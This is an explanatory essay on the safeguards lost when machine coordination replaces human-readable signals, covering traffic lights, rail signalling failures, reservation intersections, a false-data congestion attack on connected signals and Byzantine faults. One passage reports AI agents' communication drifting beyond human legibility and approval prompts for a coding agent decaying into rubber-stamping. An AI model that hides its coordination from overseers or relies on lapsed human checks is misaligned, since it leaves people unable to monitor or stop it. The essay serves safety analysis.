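# What is lost when machine coordination replaces human-readable safeguards

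## What signals, checkpoints and manual procedures do

A human-readable safeguard is a signal, checkpoint or manual procedure that people can see, understand and act on without a machine's help. Examples include traffic lights, pauses in stock trading, hand-operated switches on an electricity grid, and prompts that ask a programmer to approve the next command of an AI agent (a language model that acts through software tools). All of these slow a system down. In machine coordination, machines arrange their actions directly with one another, through messages or learned conventions, and can often do without such safeguards. Removing a safeguard removes the delay, but it usually also removes other functions the safeguard served.

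### Five functions of a traffic light

Four people may use the same traffic light for different purposes. A driver who sees a red light knows that crossing traffic may go, and waits. A pedestrian can see when cars ought to stop, without needing a receiver or an account. A police officer can see from across the street who broke the rule, and can direct traffic by hand if the light fails. A crash investigator asks witnesses what colour the light was and compares their answers with the timing that the city programmed into the roadside computer controlling it.

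The traffic light's most obvious function is to tell everyone what is allowed. The same light serves computers and people, including children on bicycles. The Federal Highway Administration's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), the US rulebook for road signs and signals, lists motorists, driving automation systems and vulnerable road users among the possible audiences for such devices.

The light also *forces a pause*. Nobody at the junction has to judge whether waiting is necessary, and the wait gives people time to notice a mistake before it does harm. The light *limits what one party can do*, since no driver, however hurried, can claim the whole junction. The controller is limited too. A separate circuit, the conflict monitor, switches the lamps to flashing if it detects a malfunction such as two conflicting greens.

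Flashing is part of the *fallback*, the way a system operates when its normal mode fails. US rules require a flasher that is independent of the controller and keeps working even if someone switches off or removes the controller. Drivers treat a flashing red as a stop sign. Finally, the light *leaves a record people can check*, in the controller's programmed timing and in the memory of anyone who was looking.

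Few safeguards do all five jobs equally well. A trading halt, which stops a market automatically or by order, mostly provides a pause. A printed checklist provides a good record but does little to set limits. The mix matters because a replacement usually reproduces the job that prompted the change, such as deciding who goes next at a junction. Designers may not notice that they have to provide for the other four separately.

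Here, "legible" means readable by people who are not part of the system. In some junction designs, each car reserves a time slot by radio. A computer may log every reservation, but a cyclist at the kerb cannot tell what is about to happen. The International Transport Forum's *Lost in Transmission*, a 2024 study of automated vehicles in cities, calls physical infrastructure "the shared reality" of drivers and everyone else on the street, but people outside the system do not share its radio messages.

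Opaque coordination is machine coordination whose messages or reasons people cannot follow even with the logs. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list communication that drifts "beyond human legibility" among the failures to expect from groups of AI agents. The most efficient signals for these agents may not be the most readable. The researchers also warn that oversight can become overloaded before people can intervene. Human oversight means people monitoring an automated system with the knowledge, time and power to stop or correct it. Legibility gives them the knowledge, but they also need pauses to give them time and manual controls to give them power.

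### Margins, fallbacks and the ways they fail

A *safety margin* is spare distance, time or capacity that absorbs an error before it does harm. A yellow light, for example, gives a driver who misjudged the approach a few seconds to clear the junction. According to FHWA, well-timed yellow intervals reduce red-light running by 36 to 50 percent and injury crashes by 12 percent.

*Graceful degradation* means losing performance step by step when parts fail, instead of collapsing at once. A junction on flashing red still moves cars, though fewer than usual. By contrast, in *A Practical Implementation of Day-3 Cooperative Intersection with Automated Connected Mini-Cars*, Farina, Todisco and colleagues (2026) ran four model cars through a crossing without lights on a test track, and all four stopped when one car's battery went flat. Their design calls for cars to revert to ordinary right-of-way rules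 in such a case, but the demonstration did not include that step.

A fallback is useful only if it survives whatever disabled the main system. In a *common-cause failure*, one event disables both, or disables many machines at once. The Cambrian lines in Wales had one in 2017. Trains there have run without lineside signals since 2011. A control centre radios each train permission to proceed and a maximum speed, which appear on a screen in the cab. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), reconstructs what happened after the signalling computer restarted itself late on 19 October.

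The restart wiped the temporary speed limits from the computer's memory, and the program that should have reloaded them had failed. As a further safeguard, signallers had to compare the limits on a control-room screen with a printed list before letting trains move. But the failed program also supplied that screen, which still held the data from before the restart and marked every limit with a green flag. The signallers released the line. The next morning, three drivers passed over it and reported nothing. No accident resulted, but a fourth driver approached a level crossing at 80 km/h, where the limit was 30 km/h, and then reported a fault with the cab display.

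This incident shows several of the five functions. No trackside sign contradicted the cab display because the railway had left such signs out, assuming the display would carry the limits. The fallback worked, and staff kept trains running on spoken and written instructions until the afternoon. RAIB found that the record was lost because technicians restoring the system did not save the event logs and newer data overwrote them. Investigators could therefore name a corrupted database only as the probable cause.

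The human check may have made the system weaker. On a French high-speed line, the supplier had moved the speed limits into memory that survives a restart. It told the investigators it had not thought the same change necessary in Wales, because the signallers were checking the screen.

A *faulty agent* breaks the rules of a coordinated system because it malfunctions, like a car that slides through a red light because its brakes have failed. A *defecting agent* breaks them on purpose, for gain or to do harm, like a driver who runs the same light because no police car is in sight. Faults occur more or less at random, so engineers can use their frequency to decide how large a safety margin to leave, but defection is concentrated where agents gain from it. A driver who knows that the cross street stays red for an extra second can enter the intersection a second late, which uses up the margin meant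 for faults.

### Why a useful safeguard can look like waste

The drawbacks of traffic lights are visible every day. IEEE Spectrum's *The Scary Efficiency of Autonomous Intersections* describes MIT simulations that compare a traffic light with a system that assigns each automated car a slot, at a crossing of two single-lane roads.

| One car arrives every | Average delay at a light | Average delay with slots |
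|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | about 5 seconds | under 1 second |
| 2.5 seconds | about 10 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| 2 seconds | 99 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

The slot system works only if every car is automated. More recently, in *LIDSA*, Lakas, Ferrag and Debbah (2026) simulated a junction where a language model assigns the right of way, and average delay fell by up to 89.1 percent. Once a faster alternative exists, people see delay at a traffic light as a drawback of the light rather than a normal part of driving, even though the light performs as it always did.

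The benefit is harder to see. Suppose a safeguard costs *c* each day, and that on any given day there is a small probability *p* of a failure in which it would prevent a loss *L*. It is worth keeping as long as *pL* is greater than *c*. Better machine coordination raises *c*, because the safeguard is now compared with a faster alternative, and lowers *p*. A lower *p* makes the safeguard less valuable, but it also means that people go longer without seeing it do anything, while *L* may stay the same or grow as vehicles cross faster and closer together. If failures come on average once in ten years, a five-year trial without the safeguard has about a 60 percent chance of meeting none, and would then look like a success however large *L* is.

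Some idle safeguards are waste. The City of Pittsburgh studied a group of intersections with ageing signals and concluded that traffic there did not warrant them. The city lists delay, red-light running and additional collisions among the effects of a signal in the wrong place. It planned to flash the lights red for 30 days from August 2025, with temporary stop signs, and then remove the signals. An unnecessary safeguard is hard to tell from a useful one because they look the same on an uneventful day.

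### Removal, decay and disregard

A safeguard can disappear in three ways, and only *physical removal* is obvious. The Northern City Line, a commuter railway into the City of London, lost its lineside signals in May 2025, and its drivers now follow in-cab displays. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reports that US federal regulators are moving to allow driverless taxis with no steering wheel and eventually perhaps no brake pedal. Some or all of the old equipment can also stay in place. The busy Thameslink route under central London has the same digital system as the Northern City Line, but Network Rail, which owns the tracks, left the lineside signals standing. FHWA lets a city that takes down its signal heads leave the poles, cabinet and cables in place.

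In *decay*, the safeguard remains in place but people stop maintaining or practising it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the approval prompts in the company's programming agent. That rate alone proves little, because most commands are harmless, so the company also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

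Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts with an automated check, and the testers had no code of their own at stake, so developers at work may well be more careful than the 13.6 percent figure implies. The decline within a session is harder to attribute to the setting, which stayed the same throughout. Users also reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes, so people evidently do use a checkpoint when it is infrequent and concerns something substantial.

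In *disregard*, people still understand and maintain the safeguard, but machines no longer respond to it. Suppose a driverless car's software does not recognise traffic cones, so the car enters a lane that a road crew has closed. Any human driver would know what the cones meant. The car's action would be an error rather than part of its design, but the effect on the crew would be the same. *Waymo Is Taking Their Cars Off All US Highways* (Torchinsky, 2026) argues that driving takes much more than following the basic rules of the road. It was prompted by the robotaxi company Waymo's decision to leave highways across the country after California banned its cars from freeways there. *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reports that transport officials in San Diego, where there had been an incident at a trolley station, were asking for more local say over how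 such vehicles operate.

An inspector can see when a safeguard has been physically removed, but finding decay requires a test, such as a drill or a planted command. Disregard shows only in how the machines behave, so a city could check every lamp and barrier it owns without detecting it.

### What kinds of evidence exist

As of December 2026, there is no evidence that any city has removed its traffic lights to accommodate automated vehicles. Pittsburgh removed signals for unrelated reasons. *Provisions for Traffic Control Devices* (2026), from California's transport department, Caltrans, treats direct messages between roadside and vehicle as a complement that adds redundancy to the visible signal. Wisconsin's transport department, WisDOT, asks agencies to consider both human and machine-led road users. A well-known proposal for automated junctions, from North Carolina State University, also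 keeps the existing lights. It would add a fourth, perhaps white, to signal human drivers to follow the car in front while automated vehicles manage the crossing (Fortune, 2024). The researchers tested it with model cars small enough to hold.

Research on junctions without lights rests mostly on simulation, which can measure delay precisely but includes only the failures its programmers thought of. Farina and colleagues note that field experiments have typically involved only two or three vehicles at a single crossing under tight control. *Miniature Testbed for Validating Multi-Agent Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2025) used five automated vehicles, then four automated vehicles and one driven by a person.

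Failures of automated systems in service, such as the one on the Cambrian line, show in detail how a safeguard's absence matters, but a single incident cannot show how often such failures happen. Partial removals of safeguards provide more data but can miss rare failures. Network Rail's *Northern City Line celebrates one year of 'no signals'* (2026) counts almost 70,000 train services since the signals came down and reports a steady improvement in reliability. Network Rail is taking the lessons to the East Coast Main Line, a much larger route. The results are good evidence about ordinary running, but they cover only one year. The Cambrian system had been in full service for six and a half years, and its signalling computer was restarting itself ten to twelve times a year, by the time a driver noticed that his speed limit was missing.

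## Crossing without traffic lights, and what one broken-down car then does

Much of the research on junctions without lights builds on a reservation protocol that Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone developed at the University of Texas at Austin. Dresner and Stone (2008) compare it to booking a hotel room in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*. A car asks in advance for part of the junction at a particular time, and may enter only if the request succeeds. They also simulated a car with a valid reservation breaking down halfway across, so their work estimates both the delay saved and the safety margin given up.

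### Reserving a path

Each car carries a program, the driver agent, that steers and brakes it. A computer at the junction, the intersection manager, handles reservations. A crossing has four steps:

1. *Request.* As the car approaches, its driver agent radios the time and speed at which it expects to arrive, the direction it wants to leave in, and the car's size and powers of acceleration and braking.
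2. *Simulated path.* The manager treats the junction as a square grid of tiles. It runs the car across this grid in a simulation and notes which tiles the car would cover at each instant. It first tries a path on which the car accelerates to its top speed, and then one at constant speed.
3. *Confirm or reject.* If another car already holds one of those tiles at the same instant on both paths, the manager rejects the request, and the car slows down and asks again. Otherwise the manager reserves the tiles and replies with the acceleration the car must keep to.
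4. *Crossing.* The car crosses exactly as confirmed. If it finds that it cannot arrive on schedule, it cancels and makes a new request.

The manager serves requests in the order they arrive. Zhong, Nejad and Lee found this rule in most of the designs they surveyed in *Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management* (2020).

Under the protocol, a car that receives no reply has no reservation and stays out of the intersection, so a lost message delays the car but cannot cause a collision. Small errors in position are also harmless, because the manager reserves tiles as if each car were slightly larger than it is and might arrive slightly early or late.

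Dresner and Stone kept these margins small on purpose. Two cars leaving by the same lane need about a second between them, in case the one in front is slow. The system requires this gap only on the tiles at the edge of the junction. Requiring it on every tile would have been simpler, but it would have ruled out what they call "close calls", cars passing just in front of or behind one another, which make the system efficient.

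### Where the time saved comes from

In a simulation with three lanes on each approach and a speed limit of 25 metres per second (90 km/h), the average delay stayed at or below 0.35 seconds. With one lane on each approach, a grid of only four tiles added less than a tenth of a second per car, in traffic too heavy for any of the traffic lights Dresner and Stone tried. They reported that delays fell overall by a factor of about 100.

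*Revisiting Street Intersections Using Slot-Based Systems* (Tachet, Santi and colleagues, 2016), the MIT analysis behind the delays tabulated earlier, explains a good part of the gain from giving each car a time slot. Every time a traffic light changes, the junction spends five to eight seconds on amber and works far below its capacity. Engineers therefore keep the changes infrequent, and cars queue. With slots, switching from one road to the other takes only about 1.5 seconds, so the right of way can alternate car by car. Cars also adjust their speed well before the junction and arrive moving, which avoids the delay of restarting a queue. MIT News attributes the saving to a steady middle speed at which cars can keep moving.

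Tachet and colleagues compared two ways of assigning slots. Serving cars in order of arrival gave the junction barely more capacity than a traffic light, while letting cars from the same road cross in small groups doubled the capacity. With one car every two seconds, the heaviest traffic in the earlier table, cars served in order of arrival waited 5 seconds on average, about twice as long as cars in groups. Journeys also became more predictable, as the standard deviation of the delay fell from about 87 seconds with the light to under 2 seconds with groups.

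Groups help because of a safety rule. Tachet and colleagues require a full stopping distance between consecutive cars from different roads, but only a shorter following distance between cars from the same road, so grouping cars by road means the longer gap is needed less often. Dresner and Stone's protocol has no such rule, and cars from different roads may cross almost touching. The two studies use different road layouts, so their results do not show how much time the closer spacing saves. They do suggest that a junction can keep a stopping distance between conflicting cars and still gain a good deal from quick changeovers and from cars arriving already in motion, with the rest of the gain coming from a smaller safety margin.

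### Versions that keep the lights

A human driver cannot make a reservation by radio. If a junction ran on reservations alone, any remaining lights would have to stay red, and Dresner and Stone note that human drivers would be stuck indefinitely. They therefore designed a version that uses both lights and reservations. When a lane has a green light, the manager treats every tile that a car from that lane might use as taken, even if no car is there. Human drivers obey the lights as they do now. An automated car facing a red light may still cross if it can reserve a path through the remaining tiles.

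How much this helps depends on how many drivers are human. When many are, the lights give each approach a green in turn, much as ordinary lights do. With half the drivers human, automated cars waited slightly less than human drivers, who waited no longer than at an ordinary light. Once fewer than about one driver in ten is human, the manager can give a green to a single lane at a time, which leaves more of the junction free for reservations. Average delay then drops sharply, but human drivers must wait while every other lane takes its turn. With 5 percent human drivers, they waited longer than at an ordinary light except in heavy traffic. Dresner and Stone consider this a fair trade-off, since the other 95 percent benefit. The remaining human drivers would still get worse service than before, even though the lights were still in place.

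A proposal from North Carolina State University would keep the existing traffic lights and add a fourth, which tells human drivers to follow the car in front. During this "white phase", automated cars agree among themselves on who goes when, and each leads a group of human-driven cars through. NC State's *Researchers Propose a Fourth Light on Traffic Signals* reports that in simulation delay fell by 3 percent when 10 percent of cars were automated, and by 10.7 percent when 30 percent were. The paper's abstract gives much larger reductions compared with a conventional signal that adapts to traffic, from 40.2 to 98.9 percent depending on the automated share. When too few automated cars are approaching, the junction goes back to red, yellow and green, so drivers use the fallback daily and stay familiar with it.

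The white light preserves some of what a traffic light does for people, since a driver can see that automated cars are in charge. But it conveys less than a green light, which shows that conflicting traffic has a red. A driver on white has to trust the car in front. The researchers also assume in their model that human-driven cars can share their positions by radio, so the results do not cover an older car with no transmitter.

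### People and cars outside the network

Zhong and colleagues concluded that, with few exceptions, junction designs without lights do not work with human-driven vehicles. That will limit their use for a long time. Aviral Shrivastava, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told ASU News for *Smart transportation systems need to reckon with rogues* (2020) that he expected automated and human-driven cars to share the road "for an extended period of time."

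Sensors can at least detect an unconnected car. *Miniature Testbed for Validating Multi-Agent Cooperative Autonomous Driving* combined roadside sensors with radio messages. When a human-driven car entered the model junction, the sensors detected it and the system held back the automated cars until it had crossed. When the sensors missed an automated car, the car's own messages still gave its position. The unconnected driver crossed safely because the system could set aside its schedule for one car. A test with five cars at a model junction doesn't show how often the system could do this in dense traffic.

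Pedestrians and cyclists get much less attention. Dresner and Stone propose push-button crossings that give a person enough time to cross. They say that adding these "follows naturally" from the version with lights, but they did not simulate any. Tachet and colleagues model only vehicle flows in their main analysis. Asian Scientist's *Slot Intersections Could Mean The Death Of Traffic Lights* nevertheless repeats a claim that slot-based junctions "can easily accommodate pedestrian and bicycle crossing".

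A rough calculation suggests that accommodating pedestrians may not be so easy. Someone walking at 1.2 metres per second needs about 35 seconds to cross a road with six lanes each way, if each lane is 3.5 metres wide. In Dresner and Stone's busiest six-lane tests, ten cars arrived at the junction every second, so about 350 would arrive in that time. Those that needed to use the same arm of the junction would have to wait. A push button can create the gap, but this brings back the pause that the reservations were meant to remove. At a busy urban crossing, where somebody presses the button every minute or two, much of the time saved in the simulations might be lost.

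The best simulated evidence on pedestrians comes from the white phase, a design that keeps traffic lights and ordinary walk signals. NC State's *New Traffic Signal Would Improve Travel Time for Both Pedestrians and Vehicles* reports that average delay at the junction fell by up to 27 percent as the share of automated cars rose. Adding the white phase reduced delay by up to 14.7 percent. Pedestrians also waited less. These gains are smaller than those in the car-only simulations.

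Pedestrians need safety as well as short waits. *Making intersections safer with I2V communication* (2018) lists hazards that automated vehicles will not entirely remove, including hidden approaches and signals that leave it unclear who has the right of way. It proposes that the junction compute the missing information and send it to those who need it, but this helps only those with a receiver.

Evans, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadside Unit for Infrastructure Assisted Intersection Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, built a small junction that signals to both vehicles and people. They drove two full-size electric vehicles at about walking to jogging pace around a car park with a crosswalk and a physical traffic light. The vehicles received the light's timing by radio and adjusted their speed to arrive on green. They braked and accelerated up to 75 percent less than a human driver,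 though their average speed was slightly lower. Connected vehicles did not need a yellow light, so the team used yellow to show anyone nearby that the connection had failed. The team describe the system as a teaching tool and tested it only at low speed and with almost no traffic.

### Stopping one car at random

A reservation specifies where a car will be at each moment, and a car with a burst tyre can't follow it. Such a failure is more dangerous under this protocol than on an ordinary road, because a driver agent ignores the other cars its sensors detect inside the junction. It has to ignore them, since near misses are normal there and a car that braked for each apparent collision would never get across on schedule.

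Dresner and Stone (2008), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Failure at Intersections of Autonomous Vehicles*, measured the consequences in simulation. They chose a random point in the junction, drew one line through it in each direction, and instantly stopped the first car to cross either line. Any car that touched a stopped car also stopped and stayed there. They then counted crashed cars for another 60 seconds and averaged the results over many runs. They deliberately made the traffic heavy, with a total of five cars per second arriving at the three-lane junction and ten at the six-lane one.

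With no safety measures, an average of 27.9 cars crashed at three lanes and 90.9 at six. The manager kept confirming reservations for tiles already covered in wrecks, and cars drove into the wrecks at their reserved times. At three lanes, the wrecks had filled the junction after about 50 seconds, but at six, cars were still crashing when the count ended, so 90.9 understates the final total.

As a safety measure, the manager rejects all further requests and broadcasts an emergency signal as soon as it registers a crash. A car that receives the signal and can still stop before the junction does so, even if it has a reservation. A car already inside starts responding to its sensors again and brakes if it detects a collision coming. Dresner and Stone considered making every car brake at once, but concluded that this would strand cars that would otherwise have got clear and leave more obstacles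 for the others to hit.

| Average number of cars crashed | 3 lanes, all automated | 6 lanes, all automated | 3 lanes, 5% human drivers | 6 lanes, 5% human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety measures | 27.9 | 90.9 | 19.3 | 49.3 |
| New requests rejected, no car receives the signal | 2.63 | 3.23 | 2.23 | 2.35 |
| New requests rejected, 60% of cars receive it | 1.89 | 2.69 | 1.72 | 1.98 |
| New requests rejected, all cars receive it | 1.36 | 1.77 | 1.22 | 1.50 |

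These figures include the car that the researchers stopped. When every car received the signal, the stopped car was the only one involved in 75 percent of incidents with three lanes and 60 percent with six.

Nearly all of the improvement comes from rejecting new requests. At six lanes, that alone reduces the number of cars that crash from 90.9 to 3.23, and adding the emergency signal reduces it to 1.77. Refusing entry is a crude measure that any red light performs routinely. The reservation junction lost it when the lights were removed, and the designers had to restore it as a special procedure that works only if the manager knows something is wrong.

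Fewer cars crashed in the runs with 5 percent human drivers. Dresner and Stone give two reasons. The version with lights leaves generous space around any lane with a green light, so close calls are rarer. The simulated human drivers also look where they are going, whereas the automated cars rely on the manager. Lighter traffic may be a third reason, since roughly 200 cars would have arrived at the six-lane junction over the 60 seconds, compared with 600 in the fully automated runs. About 25 percent of arriving cars crashed with human drivers present, against 15 percent without them. That comparison is rough, since a pile-up slows as it fills the junction, but the runs cannot show that a few human drivers make such a junction safer.

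### How many fewer crashes would be enough

A junction where crashes involve more cars could still be safer if it had far fewer crashes. If a crash today involves one car and a crash at a reservation junction involves *k*, the total number of crashed cars falls only when crashes are less than 1/*k* as frequent as now.

Dresner and Stone do this calculation for their worst case with the safety measures on, 3.23 cars per crash, and find that crash frequency would have to fall by 69 percent, which they round to 70. They cite a 2002 report for the Federal Highway Administration attributing over 95 percent of crashes to driver error. If automation eliminated all of those, the remaining 5 percent, at 3.23 cars each, would wreck about 16 percent as many cars as today. They conclude that collisions at junctions would fall by over 80 percent and that the system would be safer overall.

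The table applies the same reasoning to the other results.

| Case | Cars per crash | Fall in crash frequency needed to break even | Crashed cars compared with today if 95% of crashes disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 lanes, all cars receive the signal | 1.77 | 44% | 9% |
| 6 lanes, no car receives the signal | 3.23 | 69% | 16% |
| 3 lanes, no safety measures | 27.9 | 96% | 140% |
| 6 lanes, no safety measures | 90.9 | 99% | 455% |

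Without the safety measures, more cars would be wrecked than are now, even if driver error were eliminated completely. Whether the junction is safer than a traffic light depends on a procedure that would hardly ever run.

One of the assumptions is unfavourable to the system. Many crashes at junctions today involve two cars, and if that is the baseline, crash frequency would need to fall by only 38 percent with 3.23 cars per crash under the system. Other assumptions are more favourable.

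The estimate assumes that automation removes driver error without adding errors of its own. Dresner and Stone mention software faults as a possible cause of collisions but leave them out of the estimate. At 3.23 cars per crash, the system would break even with 31 percent as many crashes as today. Crashes from other causes would still amount to 5 percent of today's total, so faults in software and communications could add another 26 percent before the system lost its advantage.

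The 5 percent figure is a weaker point. It comes from roads with wide margins, where a car that stalls in a junction usually causes only a queue and so never appears in crash statistics. In a reservation junction, with another car due on the next tile a moment later, the same breakdown may well cause a collision. The 2002 report attributed about 2 percent of crashes to vehicle failures. If breakdowns led to crashes ten times as often without those margins, that 2 percent would become 20, and the predicted fall in crashed cars would shrink from about 84 percent to about 26. Nobody knows the true multiple, because it depends on how often cars fail in junctions without hitting anything, which neither the simulation nor the crash statistics recorded.

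Detection also has to be immediate. The main results assume that a crashed car reports itself at once, using something like the sensor that triggers an airbag. If its radio is broken, the manager has to learn of the crash from cameras or another car, which takes time. Dresner and Stone tested delays of one, three and five seconds. A five-second delay was about as bad as having no car receive the emergency signal. For short delays, each second did about as much harm as having another 20 percent of cars miss the signal, and the effects of the two problems added together. With longer delays, the toll approaches what it would be without safety measures, because they can't start until the manager knows about the crash.

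The experiment tested only one kind of failure, a car that stops dead. The researchers chose it to disrupt as much traffic as possible, and left locked steering, blowouts, stuck accelerators and failed brakes for future work. A car with a stuck accelerator leaves its reserved tiles and may hit several other cars before it stops, so a dead stop may not be the worst case.

Finally, counting cars does not measure injuries, because one side impact at high speed can kill, while a dozen cars may bump into a pile slowly enough for everyone to walk away. Dresner and Stone tried to allow for this by adding up the squares of the speeds at which cars collided, since the energy of an impact grows with the square of speed. At six lanes, rejecting new requests cut this total by a factor of more than 25, and the emergency signal halved what remained. But rejecting requests made no difference for about the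 first three seconds, because cars that already held reservations kept coming at full speed. They did not calculate this total for crashes at traffic lights, so the break-even calculation can only compare numbers of cars.

None of this refutes the conclusion that the system could be safer. The margin between 69 percent and 95 percent is wide, and the assumed one-car crash makes it wider. But the 80 percent figure is an estimate based on one simulated failure and on a statistic from a different kind of road.

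### Later work on lost messages and hidden failures

More recent research has dealt mainly with communication, which is easier to test than a breakdown at speed. *Mode 0* (2026) models a central unit that advises vehicles on how to share a radio channel to deliver their safety messages. Under randomly arriving traffic, losing 30 percent of the advice reduced the share of safety messages delivered by less than one percentage point. When the unit failed altogether, vehicles fell back on the standard method of sharing the channel, and delivery settled at about 89 percent. This is close to the usual level for that method, but the uncertainty was too large to show that the fallback is fully as good. All the vehicles in the study travelled in the same direction. At a junction, vehicles' relative positions change much faster, so old information would matter more.

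*A Robust Cooperative Vehicle Coordination Framework for Intersection Crossing* (2025) deals with crossing traffic. When a car's report fails to arrive, the manager predicts where the car is and plans around the uncertainty. It also chooses which car to request a report from next based on how urgent each car's situation is. This keeps traffic moving during gaps in communication, when a simpler system would have to wait. The prediction works if a car has lost its radio but is still driving normally, but it could be badly wrong if the car stopped reporting because it crashed.

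Silence can therefore mean two things, and the safest response is to stop. Evans and colleagues instead have a vehicle that loses its connection keep its current target speed. That may be acceptable in a car park with a visible signal and two vehicles, but it would be reckless at a reservation junction with dense traffic.

An intersection manager could also check for faulty cars before they arrive. Buckman, Sreeram and colleagues (2023), in *Infrastructure-based End-to-End Learning and Prevention of Driver Failure*, trained a neural network to spot such cars from their movements alone. In a miniature city, they gave one-tenth-scale cars faults such as erratic steering, a misplaced lane line or excessive speed. On the real hardware, the network was right at least 84 percent of the time, and it could warn other cars approaching the junction.

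That accuracy would be too low for a public road, where very few cars are faulty. If one car in a thousand had a fault, and the network misjudged good and faulty cars at the same rate, only about one warning in 190 would be correct. A junction that closed for every warning would be closed for much of the day. The method also depends on faults that show up beforehand, so it could not warn of a tyre that bursts in the middle of the junction.

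Two older proposals reduce how much depends on the messages. In *Aiding Autonomous Vehicles with Fault-tolerant V2V Communication* (2017), a car's own sensors handle all the basic driving, and messages only make it more efficient. *Distributed Algorithm for Collision Avoidance at Road Intersections* (Savic, Schiller and Papatriantafilou, 2017) describes how two cars can agree on who goes first without a manager. Each car announces that it is about to enter. Until it has evidence that the other car received the announcement, it brakes hard enough to stop before the area where their paths cross. The method is safe however many messages go missing in a row, and it added little delay on real radio data. It assumes that messages eventually arrive and that neither car sends false ones.

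For breakdowns inside the junction, the most direct answer came from Stone's own group. Au, Fok and colleagues (2012), in *Evasion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles at Intersections*, point out that rejecting new requests does nothing for cars already inside or too close to stop. Left to improvise, two drivers may swerve into each other, or find no free space to swerve into. (Their paper also describes the 2008 result as a possible 77 percent drop in vehicles per accident. The 2008 papers in fact estimated an increase per accident, offset by fewer accidents.)

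In the revised protocol, the manager prepares escape plans before it lets a car in. For each request, it simulates a set of known failures, such as a blowout or a loss of power, at every moment of the crossing. For each case, it looks for a plan in which every other car either continues as before or turns in a new direction and brakes. It rejects the request unless it finds a plan for every case. If it does, it reserves the car's path and the space the escapes would need. Several escape plans can share the same tiles because the manager would carry out only one of them.

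Reserving space that a car will probably never use is a safety margin. For failures on the list, it guarantees that no car still unharmed when the plan starts will crash afterwards, provided that the manager detects the failure within a set time and no second failure happens at nearly the same moment. In the demonstration, which used two small robots, one stalled in the junction and the other turned left without hitting it. Au and colleagues left for later work how much traffic the junction would lose as the list of failures grew.

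## One dishonest or faulty participant in a system that trusts its messages

A junction manager can plan around a broken-down car only if it has data on where each car is, and most of that data comes from the cars' own messages. A car can drive normally while reporting the wrong position, either because a sensor is faulty or because its owner wants a shorter wait or wants to cause a jam.

The effect of one false report depends on how the system combines reports. Suppose five cars report that they will reach a junction in 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 seconds, and the last one then changes its report to 60. The median stays at 6 seconds, but the average rises from 6 to 16.4. A rule that holds the green light for the last car now holds it for 60 seconds instead of 8. Adding cars that report accurately reduces the effect on the average, but not on a rule that waits for the last arrival.

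### A signal controller fed by connected cars

The Intelligent Traffic Signal System (I-SIG), sponsored by the US Department of Transportation, had a rule of that kind. Cars broadcast their position and speed by radio, and a roadside computer uses the data to decide how long each green light lasts and which comes next. Drivers see ordinary traffic lights. In tests at real junctions in Anthem, Arizona, and Palo Alto, California, the system cut total delay by 26.6 percent.

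Chen, Yin and colleagues at the University of Michigan examined how a single car could disrupt I-SIG by sending false data in *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (2018). They ran the system's software on 873 snapshots of simulated traffic and searched each one for the most harmful false report. With every car connected, one car could raise total delay by up to 68.1 percent. I-SIG normally cuts delay to 73.4 percent of its previous level, so a 68.1 percent increase would bring it to about 123.4 percent, worse than without the system. This calculation combines a road test with a simulation and uses the most harmful report the researchers could find, so it is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

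The result surprised the researchers because I-SIG minimises the total delay of typically more than 100 vehicles, so one vehicle should hardly matter. They traced it to a shortcut in how the software plans. It can in theory plan as many rounds of green lights ahead as it needs, but the roadside computer has to finish planning within the shortest permitted green, usually 5 to 7 seconds, so the developers had it look only two stages ahead. Within two stages each direction gets a single green, and the software tries to serve every car before it tries to reduce delay, which gave the last car to arrive far too much influence on the plan.

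Planning further ahead largely fixed this. In a simulation of a real junction where every car was connected, false data from one car increased total delay by 66.7 percent when the software planned two stages ahead and by 4.8 percent when it planned five.

The longer plan did not help while some cars had no radio. I-SIG estimates the positions of those cars from the connected cars' reports, so one false report can distort its estimates for many cars at once. The team based its simulation on vehicle counts from an hour of afternoon traffic filmed at the real junction. An hour of sustained false reports raised total delay by 133 to 193 percent, depending on the share of connected cars. In a run with 75 percent connected, cars waiting to turn left overflowed their lane and blocked the traffic behind them. During the jam, about 22 percent of vehicles on that approach needed more than 7 minutes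 for a trip that normally took half a minute.

I-SIG stops estimating once 95 percent of cars are connected. The US Department of Transportation expected that to take 25 to 30 years from the start of a mandate, so for decades I-SIG would normally have relied on estimates, which make it more vulnerable.

### What the remaining safeguards did

Chen and colleagues assumed that the system's digital certificates worked perfectly, so every message carried a valid signature and the roadside computer always knew which car had sent it. The false reports still got through, because a signature proves who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the position it reports is true.

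The limits on green time gave more protection. The signal hardware enforces a minimum and a maximum for every green, whatever command the planning software sends, and a yellow and a short all-red period follow before the next green. False data could extend a green only to its maximum, and the harm it caused was queues. A reservation junction would have no lights and no such hardware to limit the effect of a false message on moving cars, so the message could cause a collision.

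But the limits apply to each green separately, and the jam built up over many greens that were all within the rules. The blocked left-turn lane was getting its guaranteed minimum, which was too short to clear the queue, because the software had counted many nonexistent cars in the neighbouring lanes.

Chen and colleagues concluded that the junction needs a source of information that the sender cannot easily control. Many junctions already have detectors buried under the stop line to count vehicles, and cameras could add detail. The researchers left it to later work to combine these into a check that is accurate and hard to evade.

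### Why three parties cannot outvote one traitor

Computer scientists call a participant that may send anything at all, including different messages to different recipients, a *Byzantine* fault. The term covers faulty agents and defecting agents alike, because the others often cannot tell which they are dealing with. It comes from Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, who imagined generals camped around a city and communicating only by messenger. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and any of them, the commander included, may be a traitor. The generals need a procedure that meets two conditions:

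1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
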